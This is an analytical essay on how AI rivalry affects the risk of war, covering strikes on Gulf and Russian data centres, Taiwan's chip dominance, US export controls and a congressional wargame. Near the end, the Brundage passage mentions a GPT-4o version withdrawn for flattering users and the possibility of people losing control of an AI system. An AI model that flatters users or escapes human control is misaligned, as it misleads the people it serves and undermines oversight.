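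The Ukrainian strikes came closer than the Iranian ones to an attack on a rival's AI programme. Yandex's site at Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers it used to train its AI models, and its site at Vladimir housed the third. But President Volodymyr Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation, saying "We always respond in mirror-like fashion", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Yandex would not say whether the attack on Sasovo had damaged the supercomputers there. Western sanctions make such machines hard for Russia to replace, and The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the strikes as a further burden on an industry already short of chips and electricity. Their long-term effect on Russian AI is still uncertain.

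Russia has nuclear weapons and Ukraine does not, so the strikes also show that a nuclear arsenal does not always protect the data centres where a country trains its AI. This evidence is limited because the two countries had been at war for more than four years and were already bombing each other's refineries, ports and warehouses. A surprise attack on a Chinese or American laboratory in peacetime would be a much bigger step.

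### Why they are hard to defend

Data centres are fixed targets, and their guards, fences and cameras cannot stop a drone. An attacker does not have to hit the servers to shut a site down. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Financial Times that destroying some of the cooling units can take a site fully offline (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

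Owners can protect data centres by jamming drones, hanging nets to catch them, buying interceptors, or putting the servers underground. They can also keep spare parts to repair damage quickly. Winter-Levy points out that such protection is expensive and makes a data centre less profitable. Building far from cities, as supporters of MAIM recommend, would spare bystanders from the blast but would not prevent a strike from interrupting a bank's payments.

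The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country instead of building it at one site in Abu Dhabi. Dispersal would make the campus harder to disable in a single raid, but it would also create more targets, each needing defences.

### Whether military AI influenced the choice of target

Iran's Fars news agency said the country had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. Tom's Hardware reported a slightly different explanation, that the IRGC chose Bahrain because AWS hosted American military computing there.

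The suspicion had some basis. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Several news organisations reported that American forces used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that runs on AWS, to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for turning the Gulf's data centres to military use.

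AWS has data centres around the world, and no public evidence connects American military AI to the three in the Gulf that were damaged on 1 March. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep its defence data on American soil or on Defense Department premises. If any military did use the Gulf sites, it was more likely for running AI than for storing data, according to the article, because computers close to the fighting respond faster. An American Air Force contractor said the attacks might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational data.

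Jarnecki and Sylvia think Iran very probably meant to hit the UAE sites but is highly unlikely to have known whether they did any military work. They suggest other motives: damaging the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurting American technology companies and their share prices, and disrupting ordinary people's lives. This fits the rest of Iran's campaign, which also hit airports, hotels and oil and gas facilities. The site Iran claimed to have singled out, in Bahrain, was the only one not hit directly, and Just Security could not tell whether the drone had missed it or been aimed at something else.

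Military use of AI may well have made American technology companies more attractive as targets, and it gave Iran a justification. But there is only weak evidence that it determined which buildings the drones hit, because the companies would have been valuable economic targets anyway.

### What the law of war says

Under the law of war, every building is either a military objective or civilian, and so protected from attack. To be a military objective, a building must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but Just Security treats the definition as customary law that binds them.

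Amazon's contract with the Pentagon therefore does not make every Amazon building a lawful target. A data centre can be one only if it serves the military now or is going to, so having once helped to train a military AI model is not enough. The law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that a data centre used solely or primarily for military purposes is a lawful target, and he includes centres that support the Pentagon's cloud contract.

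The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a building as civilian if there is doubt about its status. The attacker must also settle the question before the attack, so bombing a data centre to find out whether it helps the enemy is unlawful. Iran's own explanation therefore counts against it. But without public evidence that any military used the sites, outsiders cannot be certain whether the strikes were lawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also finds that the public record does not establish that they were lawful.

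A data centre that runs both a bank's website and an army's targeting software is a harder case. On the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but governments disagree about whether that harm includes damage to the civilian parts of the building. The United States and Israel do not count it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross does. The Committee would also expect an attacker to consider less harmful methods, such as a cyberattack on the military's servers alone.

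Under either approach, an attacker must count foreseeable injuries and deaths, such as those that follow when a hospital loses its computer systems, but can ignore mere inconvenience. Losing access to bank accounts in Dubai would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Most of the disruption in the Gulf, which was the part of the attack that most people noticed, therefore carried little or no legal weight.

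Governments are supposed to take feasible steps to keep civilians out of danger, and one is to keep military data out of civilian data centres. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence ministry, so civilian services were unaffected when North Korea attacked that centre in 2017. Other governments want the most advanced commercial computing for their armed forces, and Israel has argued that its own data centres cannot provide the same capabilities.

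### AI as a cause of war and as a target

Iran attacked the data centres in a war that had already begun for other reasons, mainly the dispute over its nuclear programme. Iran was not competing to build superintelligence, and the loss of Amazon servers that ran banks and delivery apps would not have changed who built it first. The war would probably have happened without the AI boom, so its deaths should not be counted as harm from faster AI development. The strikes are also weak evidence about whether China would bomb an American laboratory that was about to gain a decisive lead.

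The strikes offer some evidence on whether sabotaging data centres would work. A few drones put data centres out of service for months, so the physical part of the sabotage that MAIM describes is easier than it might appear, at least against unprotected sites near the attacker. But most of Amazon's customers moved their work to other regions, and a large AI developer with spare computing power could do the same. This supports the critics who doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Yandex was in a worse position because it could not easily buy new chips.

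### How more data centres change the cost of war

The expected number of deaths from war is the chance of a war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. An AI race could raise the chance of war, and building data centres in more countries could raise the number killed, even if AI gives nobody a new reason to fight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has a 10% chance of war over the next decade and that the war would kill 10,000 people. The expected death toll is 1,000. If hospitals and water companies come to rely on data centres that an enemy can bomb, the same war might kill 12,000, raising the expected toll to 1,200. A 12% chance of a war that kills 10,000 would have the same expected toll. If both the chance of war and its death toll rose, the expected toll would be 1,440.

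Nobody has shown that attacks on data centres have added many deaths. The Russian outages that affected glucose monitors suggest how such attacks could kill, since people with diabetes rely on these devices to decide how much insulin to take. The risk will probably grow as hospitals and utilities use AI for more of their work. In the Gulf and its neighbours, about 1.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity was running in August 2026, while developers were working on another 2.6 gigawatts and planning 13.8 more, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in Mehr News' *زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی در سایه جنگ*. If they built everything, capacity would be about eleven times the August level.

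The harm from a strike on a data centre depends heavily on where the backups are. Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. Russian policy and Western sanctions have concentrated Russia's critical systems in data centres at home, so DIESL considers Russia more exposed than Ukraine. Many governments want to keep their data and AI within their own borders to avoid depending on foreign companies. That protects them if a foreign supplier cuts them off, but it could make a war at home more harmful.

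Building data centres in more countries could also bring war to neutral ones. UNIDIR warns that an army's cloud computing may run partly in neutral states, and that its enemy might feel compelled to strike there. A war between the United States and China could therefore expose any country that hosted data centres for either side to attack. Such attacks would endanger more people and could draw in more governments, so here the harm from a war is hard to separate from the likelihood of a larger one.

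In Powell's model, states are less likely to fight when war destroys more of what they are fighting over. But damage deters a government only if that government expects to suffer from it. The damage to Amazon's sites hurt Amazon, its customers and two Gulf states, and Iran probably struck partly to cause such losses. A vulnerable data centre in a third country can therefore make a war more destructive without making the attacker much less willing to fight.

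Speed affects the cost because data centres are easier to protect before they are built. The UAE may disperse most of its AI campus, but Reuters does not expect the change to affect the first phase, a $30 billion project already under construction. A slower build-out would give governments more time to arrange backups and decide which sites need defences. They might not use that time, since protection costs money and there may never be another attack.

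## Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan could start even if no government feared a rival's superintelligence. China claims the island, which it does not govern, and has repeatedly refused to rule out taking it by force. Taiwan also makes most of the chips that train the leading AI models, so an AI race might make this old dispute more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues state in a single sentence that it would, but not by how much. That depends on how heavily the world relies on Taiwan's factories and how the chips affect each side's reasons to fight.

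### Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Taiwan's advanced chips, using other firms' designs. North American customers such as Nvidia and AMD account for 75% of its revenue, according to The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs*.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Taiwan makes 97% of the world's high-end chips and called this a strategic vulnerability (徐 (2026), *美財長點名台灣！全球97%高階晶片在台製造 示警戰略脆弱性*). Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, puts the island's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90%, and its share of AI servers at about the same (ABC Color (2026), *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA*). Both men had a reason to choose a high figure, since Bessent's government wants companies to make more chips in the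 United States and Lin wants Americans to see Taiwan as indispensable.

The research firm TrendForce has given much lower figures. It put Taiwan's share of capacity at 68% for processes of 16 nanometres (nm) and below, and at 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced way to print a chip (van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*). A smaller nanometre number means a newer process, and most leading AI chips need 7 nm or less. The gap between 68% and 97% exists partly because TrendForce counts 16 nm as advanced, so the higher figures are probably more accurate for AI.

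TSMC also has competition in the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third (TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026)). But selling a first device is much easier than making AI chips in the quantities Nvidia needs, and TechInsights still describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity.

### How long a replacement would take

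TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States. After five years of construction, its first Arizona plant is increasing production of 4 nm chips and contributing to profits (Chen 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). The second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and in January TSMC expected mass production there in the second half of 2027. Equipment for the third should arrive in September 2027, and workers are preparing the site of the fourth.

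In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already promised to invest in the United States. The plan now covers 12 chip factories and a research centre (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*). President Trump has said the expansion will raise the American share of chipmaking to 50%. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered that TSMC has 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States will never match that number (TechNews, 2026, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*).

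TrendForce's forecasts are closer to Kung's view. The firm expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall from 68% to 60% in 2027 while the American share rose from 12% to 17%. In a later forecast, reported by SemiMedia, Taiwan still makes about 55% of the world's advanced chips in 2030.

If Taiwan's factories stopped working in 2030, the rest of the world would be making 45% of the previous total and would have to increase its output to about 2.2 times that level to make up the loss. TrendForce expects American contract chipmaking to grow by 8.4% a year, and at that rate the expansion would take ten years. Governments would spend heavily to go faster, but TSMC's first Arizona plant took five years in peacetime, with the company's engineers in Taiwan available to help.

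New plants would also use older technology than Taiwan's. At the start of 2026, TSMC's Arizona factory was several years behind those in Taiwan, although it made its older chips about as reliably. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that even a faster transfer of the newest process would take at least a year, and that for practical reasons the company would continue to introduce new processes in Taiwan. Emergency plants would therefore probably take about five years to make much difference and close to ten to replace Taiwan's output.

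### What the chips add to the prize

Taiwan's chip industry makes the island more valuable, but an invader probably could not keep it running. Experts doubt that the United States can easily copy the industry because it depends on decades of experience, a highly specialised workforce and a complete network of suppliers. An invasion would break up that workforce and network even if no missile hit a factory, because many engineers would flee and foreign suppliers would stop servicing the machines. China therefore has little reason to invade to capture TSMC.

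China might still benefit from stopping Taiwan's chip factories if the United States lost more than China did, because each government in an AI race cares about its position relative to the other. A blockade of Taiwan could hold back American AI more than an attack on any single data centre, and China could impose one without firing on American soil. But American companies' existing data centres would keep running. The companies would lose their planned growth, but a laboratory already close to superintelligence might finish its work with the chips it had.

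The same reasoning gives Washington a stronger motive to reject even a peaceful settlement that brings TSMC under Beijing's control, since the factories would remain intact and the chips would keep their value. This is the clearest way AI makes a bargain over Taiwan harder to reach.

### The silicon shield

Some people think Taiwan's chips make war less likely. According to this idea, known as the silicon shield, China will not attack because it needs the chips, and the United States will defend the island because it needs them too.

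Lin used the second half of this argument in a November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, writing that the United States is competing with China for dominance in AI and needs Taiwan in order to win. The State Department replied that Taiwan is America's fourth-largest trading partner and a leader in advanced manufacturing. It also welcomed TSMC's new investment in Arizona (China Money Network, *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race*, 2026), but did not promise to defend the island. The United States does depend heavily on Taiwan. Its trade deficit with the island exceeded $147.6 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and computer chips and other components account for much of it.

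But dependence on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a stronger reason to prevent a war than to join one. Once Chinese missiles were landing on Taiwan, the factories would probably stop whatever the Americans did, and a president might decide that the chips were already lost. The Arizona plants are also slowly weakening the American half of the shield, because a government that could get half of its advanced chips at home would have less at stake in Taiwan. TSMC and Taiwanese officials have said that the company will keep its best technology on the island, which preserves some of that dependence.

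Even if the shield makes war less likely, it could leave the expected number of deaths almost unchanged by making American intervention more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war would kill 100,000 people if the United States stayed out and 500,000 if it joined. Without the shield, there is a 10% chance of war and a 50% chance that the United States would join it. The average war would then kill 300,000 people, so the expected toll is 30,000. If the shield cuts the chance of war to 7% but raises the chance of American intervention to 80%, the average war would kill 420,000 people, and the expected toll is 29,400.

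The more China would lose if TSMC stopped production, the more reason it has not to attack Taiwan. That loss depends largely on American export controls, which limit the TSMC chips Chinese companies can get.

### Export controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its rules also apply to companies outside the United States, including TSMC. In the past two years it has tightened some of these rules and loosened others.

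In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on advanced computing products and chipmaking equipment, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). In January 2026 it loosened its policy on certain chips bound for China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. The rule limits a company's shipments of such a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It also bars companies from diverting factory capacity away from American customers to make chips for China, and requires Chinese buyers to screen anyone who might use the chips remotely.

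Between December 2025 and May 2026, the bureau licensed the sale of more than 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *واشنطن تشدد الخناق على الرقائق الصينية* (2026)). It is unclear how many arrived, and Nvidia says it later stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. Chinese companies have also bought chips on the black market, and American officials say billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware has reached China over the past few years.

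A stricter rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries instead of importing chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). An H200 is rated at a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, a tiny number by the standards of the leading laboratories. A data centre that already has such chips may need permission before it starts renting them to Chinese customers.

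The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report what they do. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that officials never enforced.

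The manufacturing part of the new rule matters most for Taiwan. TSMC could previously check a Chinese customer's design itself and make the chip if it was not powerful enough to need a licence. The rule now presumes that these customers' advanced chips need one. TSMC has therefore told Chinese designers that it will halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until they get American licences, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Without a licence, designers can generally order only 28 nm and 40 nm chips, with no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect.

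Taiwan is moving in the same direction. Kung said in October that his ministry would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its list of controlled goods, but he gave no date. Shipping them to China without permission would then be a crime (The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*).

The controls may change again. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal authority to regulate rented computing power, because the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover such services and had asked Congress for a new law. Washington also uses the controls in trade negotiations. It has suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend its restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. In exchange, China has suspended its limits on rare earth exports (Crowell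 & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026).

### Whether the controls weaken the shield

If China cannot buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose when the factories stop. American export controls may therefore remove one of China's reasons for restraint, even though officials adopted them to weaken China. The licences of early 2026 had the opposite effect. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so selling H200s to Alibaba or Tencent gives those companies a stake in TSMC's survival.

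This argument is sound, but it leaves out everything else that China would lose in a war. A rough example shows how much those other losses matter. Suppose that taking Taiwan would be worth 150 to Chinese leaders and that they would lose 100 in a war whether they won or not, including 20 from the loss of advanced chips. They would expect to gain from attacking only if their chance of success was above 100/150, or 67%. If export controls have already cut off most of those chips, the loss from chips falls from 20 to 5, the total loss falls to 85, and the threshold falls to 57%.

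If Beijing also puts a value of 20 on slowing American AI, the prize rises to 170 and the threshold falls to 50%. But if the Americans are more likely to fight because they need the factories, the expected cost of war might rise by 15, which brings the threshold back up to 59%. In this example, the combined effects make China more willing to attack, lowering the threshold by about 8 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 that export controls would cause alone. They change Beijing's decision only if it puts its chance of success between 59% and 67%, since below that range it would hold back anyway and above it would attack anyway.

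China also still depends on Taiwan for many less advanced chips. TSMC can still make 28 nm and 40 nm chips for Chinese customers, and a war would cut off that supply along with much of China's other trade. The export controls greatly increase the danger of war only if access to advanced chips was a large part of what held Beijing back.

### Whether Beijing might think time is short

China would face the commitment problem if American AI were pulling far ahead with the help of Taiwan's factories. The November rule could encourage fears that this is happening. According to its text, the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced "SI" models. American officials now write "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, so the rule covers ordinary models. But a suspicious reader in Beijing could take the phrase literally.

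The gap between the two countries does not look large enough to cause panic. In July 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican member of Congress, said that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. Wildeford and Delaney had estimated six months in 2025. Both figures are rough estimates, and they are not evidence that the gap has been growing. The November rule may change that, since it has had little time to affect Chinese companies.

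If China did start to fall behind, attacking Taiwan would be an odd way to catch up, because it would not give China any chips and the resulting sanctions would probably make them harder to get. Chinese laboratories could copy American models, smuggle hardware or improve their algorithms at far less risk. China's chip designers are also developing alternatives to Nvidia's processors. A government would have a strong reason to stop everyone's supply of chips only if it had given up hope of catching up and thought the American lead would soon become decisive.

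The Arizona plants give Beijing one reason to act early and another to wait. A blockade meant to slow American AI would do more damage in 2027 than in 2035, when Americans will be making more of their own chips. But the United States may care less about Taiwan once it needs the island's chips less. If Beijing's aim is unification, the reason to wait should matter more.

Faster AI progress strengthens the first of these reasons. It increases demand for chips while Taiwan still makes most of them, and it brings forward a possible decisive American lead. Slower progress would let Arizona, Japan and Europe build more capacity before governments thought the race was about to end. But it might also give companies less reason to build those plants, since the AI boom is paying for many of them.

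### Sovereignty and the military balance

Beijing may care very little about chips when it decides what to do about Taiwan. Its claim to the island is much older than the chip industry, and Mao was already confronting the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait in 1955, more than thirty years before TSMC existed. Chinese leaders say that Taiwan is part of China, and they would presumably say so whatever it exported. On this view, the decision to attack depends on whether Chinese forces can cross the strait and defeat the defenders before American help arrives, and on whether Taiwan is moving towards formal independence.

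American intelligence agencies' latest judgement fits this view fairly well. They assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027 and still preferred unification without military action, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. This was during an intense AI competition and after years of export controls, so if chips were pushing Beijing towards war, they had not yet led it to plan an invasion for 2027.

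The assessment does not rule out a war. The agencies judged Beijing's plans for one year, and a blockade, a collision at sea or an exercise that went wrong could lead to fighting that neither government had planned. The assessment also predates the November rule, and it gives no probability for a war or a blockade.

Public statements from China and the United States over the past few months have mostly been about technology and trade. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global order in AI. American officials, including Bessent and those at the State Department, have talked about Taiwan mainly as a source of chips and investment. The two governments have extended their trade truce to January 2027 and agreed to talk about AI. None of this suggests that either expects a war soon, though a government that did might not say so.

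Even if Beijing's motive is sovereignty, chips could affect when it acts. A leader who has wanted Taiwan for decades might attack in a particular year because an attack would now do China less harm or because the United States was distracted. The sovereignty motive explains why the dispute exists and makes it less likely that AI has a large effect, but does not rule out a small one.

### What an invasion would cost

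The best-known public estimate of military losses comes from *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian and Heginbotham's report on a war game of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran the game 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its autonomy. But the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the war devastated Taiwan's economy.

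Asia Times' *Only pyrrhic victories in a Taiwan war* (2023) gives the losses by side.

| Side | Ships and aircraft lost | Personnel lost | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two aircraft carriers, among other losses | 6,960 | 3,200 |
| Taiwan | 22 ships and half its air force | 3,500 ground troops | About a third of them |
| China | 138 ships and 155 combat aircraft | 52,000 ground troops | About 9,800 |

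The last figure comes from adding up the parts of the Chinese total. Of the 52,000, 30,000 were taken prisoner after landing. In the game, 15,000 were lost at sea, half of whom were assumed to have died. The remaining 7,000 were battle casualties, of whom a third died. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* rounds the Chinese loss to 10,000. About 14,200 people die across the three sides, roughly four times the official death toll in Iran by June 2026.

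A real war would almost certainly kill more people than the table shows. The Chinese figure covers only ground troops, so it leaves out the crews of 138 ships, and the Taiwanese figure leaves out sailors and pilots. The table also omits Japanese losses and civilian deaths. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so if one in a thousand died, the civilian toll would be 23,000, more than all the military deaths in the table. The game modelled a conventional invasion and does not show what would happen if a losing side used nuclear weapons or if the first battle led to a second.

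The results depend on the designers' assumptions too. Asia Times reports four conditions for an American victory. The first is that Taiwan can contain the Chinese landing and can counterattack as China's supplies run down. Running the game 24 times helps show which assumptions matter, but does not make any of them more likely to be true. A Chinese planner who ran the same game with different assumptions might expect to win.

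A war over Taiwan would do economic damage far beyond the fighting. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost at around $10 trillion, or about 10% of the world's annual output, assuming that the United States joined the war, Taiwan's chip production stopped and trade between China and America's allies collapsed. It estimated that China would lose about 17% of its output in the first year and the United States about 7%. For a blockade without a war, it estimated losses of about 5% for the world, 9% for China and 3% for the United States. Such models are least reliable for unprecedented events, and AI companies now buy far more Taiwanese chips than they did in early 2024. But China's estimated loss was larger than America's in both cases, which makes it harder to believe that Beijing would stop the factories merely to hurt American AI.

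### A blockade and AI-enabled cyberattacks

At first, a blockade would probably kill fewer people than an invasion. The eventual death toll would depend on whether anyone tried to break the blockade and how long Taiwan could manage without imported fuel. We can learn little about this from the games described above, because they started with an invasion.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. Members of both parties played the American government, and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. The agent had been trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, a very large Chinese military exercise had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American officials did not know whether it was a bluff, a blockade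 or the start of an invasion.

Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

In the first of the game's three moves, the Americans spread their defences widely and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, so the agent attacked the ports again along with the commercial software and IT services that link shippers to the military. In the third, the agent attacked AI logistics systems that the Americans had left undefended, corrupting the data that officials would use to schedule cargo.

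CSIS concluded that cyberattacks would give Beijing time and create uncertainty more than they would do lasting damage. A delay of a few days could matter a great deal in an invasion, because the defenders' success in the earlier war games depended on Taiwan holding out until help was effective. If Chinese leaders thought cyberattacks could delay American forces for long enough, they might become more confident of success. In the example above, that added confidence could matter more than the loss of any number of chips.

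The evidence is thin, however. It comes from a single exercise, and the three to five days came from the exercise's invented rules. The agent also had an advantage because it used the Americans' moves and a second agent's predictions to choose its own. CSIS wants Congress to pay for more such exercises, which gives it a reason to present this one as instructive. The scenario does have some support outside the game, since American officials say that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon has spent years gaining access to American communications, energy and transport networks, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis.

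Faster AI progress could make such attacks cheaper and quicker, but defenders would get better tools too. McCaul worried about how much damage Anthropic's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands, given that China was only months behind. If both countries improve at about the same pace, the effect on the balance between attack and defence is unclear. The greater danger may be a period when AI is good at breaking into networks but ports and shipping firms have not yet repaired their old systems. Faster progress leaves them less time for those repairs.

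### How much of the risk comes from the speed of AI

Most of the risk of war over Taiwan would remain even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. China would still claim the island, its navy would still be growing, and the United States would still have to decide whether to intervene. AI chips add to this risk because China wants to slow American AI, the United States is reluctant to lose TSMC, and export controls reduce what China would lose in a war. The chips also lower the risk, because a war would ruin an industry that both economies depend on. The size of each effect is uncertain, and some of them offset each other.

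The effect of speed is smaller still, because Taiwan would matter to the AI industry at any pace, and Washington could restrict chips in a slow competition as well as a fast one. Speed matters mainly because it brings forward the moment when one side might expect a decisive lead, increases demand for chips before other countries can make enough of them, and leaves less time to protect the networks that American forces rely on.

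A reasonable guess is that AI rivalry accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the risk of war over Taiwan in the next decade, and that the speed of AI progress accounts for less than half of that share. If the chance of war were 10%, AI rivalry would account for 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and speed for about 1 point at most. Someone who thinks Beijing cares only about sovereignty could reasonably put both shares close to zero.

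The figures could also be much too low if Chinese leaders came to believe that winning the AI race would be decisive. A government that expected American superintelligence to end its independence within two years, and saw no way to catch up, might see Taiwan's chip factories as the easiest part of the American programme to reach. The 2026 intelligence assessment suggests that Beijing does not think this way now. A sudden jump in American AI capabilities, combined with tighter chip controls, could change that.

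## Whether speed itself raises the risk of war

An AI race combines rivalry and speed, which are separate causes of war. Governments can be bitter rivals while technology changes slowly, and friendly governments can rush to build better AI without thinking of attacking each other. Rivalry gives a government a motive to attack, while speed affects how far the balance of power shifts before the two sides can strike a new bargain. In Powell's model, the size of that shift decides whether peace holds.

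Rivalry and rapid AI progress reinforce each other, since frightened governments hurry and sudden progress frightens governments. But some policies increase one without increasing the other much. American export controls deepen the rivalry and probably slow China down, while public money for medical AI could speed up research without alarming anybody much. Because the humanitarian case is for speed, it depends on whether faster progress makes war more likely when the rivalry is no worse than before.

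### The case for a short wait

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether speed itself raises the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what would provoke them. She thinks this uncertainty drives the security dilemma, and that AI makes it worse because the signs of progress lie in private data, code and computing centres. A foreign government could also mistake a company's commercial plans for official policy.

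Faster progress could therefore be safer if rivals can watch it. Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstandings once it arrives, because she sees it mainly as a forecasting tool. Leaders could use it to estimate how sanctions would hurt their own economy, how a blockade would affect the target country's politics, or whether a proxy conflict would spread. American and Chinese systems could follow common testing procedures without either side sharing its code. If the systems produced similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

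She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see a fair amount of one another's progress, such as test results and the scale of computing. She admits that a state could lose by being open while its rival hides, and that China might prefer secrecy. She answers that states can become more open in small steps that others can check by tracking chips, auditing hardware and monitoring electricity use. She also accepts that officials might trust a mistaken forecast and base a series of decisions on it. She wants armed forces to learn the systems' faults early, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft.

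This argument depends mostly on openness, since a slow path with the same inspections would also reduce uncertainty and a fast, secret one might not. Kreps's historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so most of that dangerous period came after both sides had the technology, and building bombs faster would not obviously have shortened it.

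The forecasts would also have to be believable. Chinese leaders might suspect that an American system was designed to frighten them. Even a correct forecast that a rival would back down could encourage the system's owner to push harder.

### The case against haste

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that unrestrained competition will probably lead to an international crisis or worse. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Developers can make systems more capable by adding computing power and letting them learn by trial and error, but they don't yet know how to reliably understand or control the results. Making AI safe takes time, and being first is valuable, so companies and governments will be tempted to skip some of the safety work.

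Brundage thinks companies were already doing this in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks. Brundage acknowledges that better safety procedures explain part of the change, but he doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they could easily have found. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

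He describes four kinds of crisis that haste makes more likely. A small group might use AI to build a biological weapon or carry out a devastating cyberattack, or people might lose control of an AI system. The other two are wars between states. In a "flash war", automated weapons react to one another so quickly that the fighting becomes serious before any leader understands it, much as trading programs helped to crash the American stock market within minutes in 2010. A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent might also attack another state.

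The Cold War became fairly stable only after the superpowers had spent years developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction and building channels for talking to each other. They set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. Brundage thinks that with AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, as it already does among companies, leaving no time for this kind of learning.

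Brundage's evidence on corner-cutting is stronger for companies than for armies. A general who gives launch authority to an unreliable system risks his own country, which is more than the customers or reputation a company loses by releasing a chatbot too early. Brundage expects slow procurement and officers' preference for human control to delay military AI, but he thinks competition will make the delay intolerable. Much of his argument is also about rivalry, since governments that compete without restraint will sometimes cut corners even when AI improves slowly, although they will have more time to notice the mistakes.

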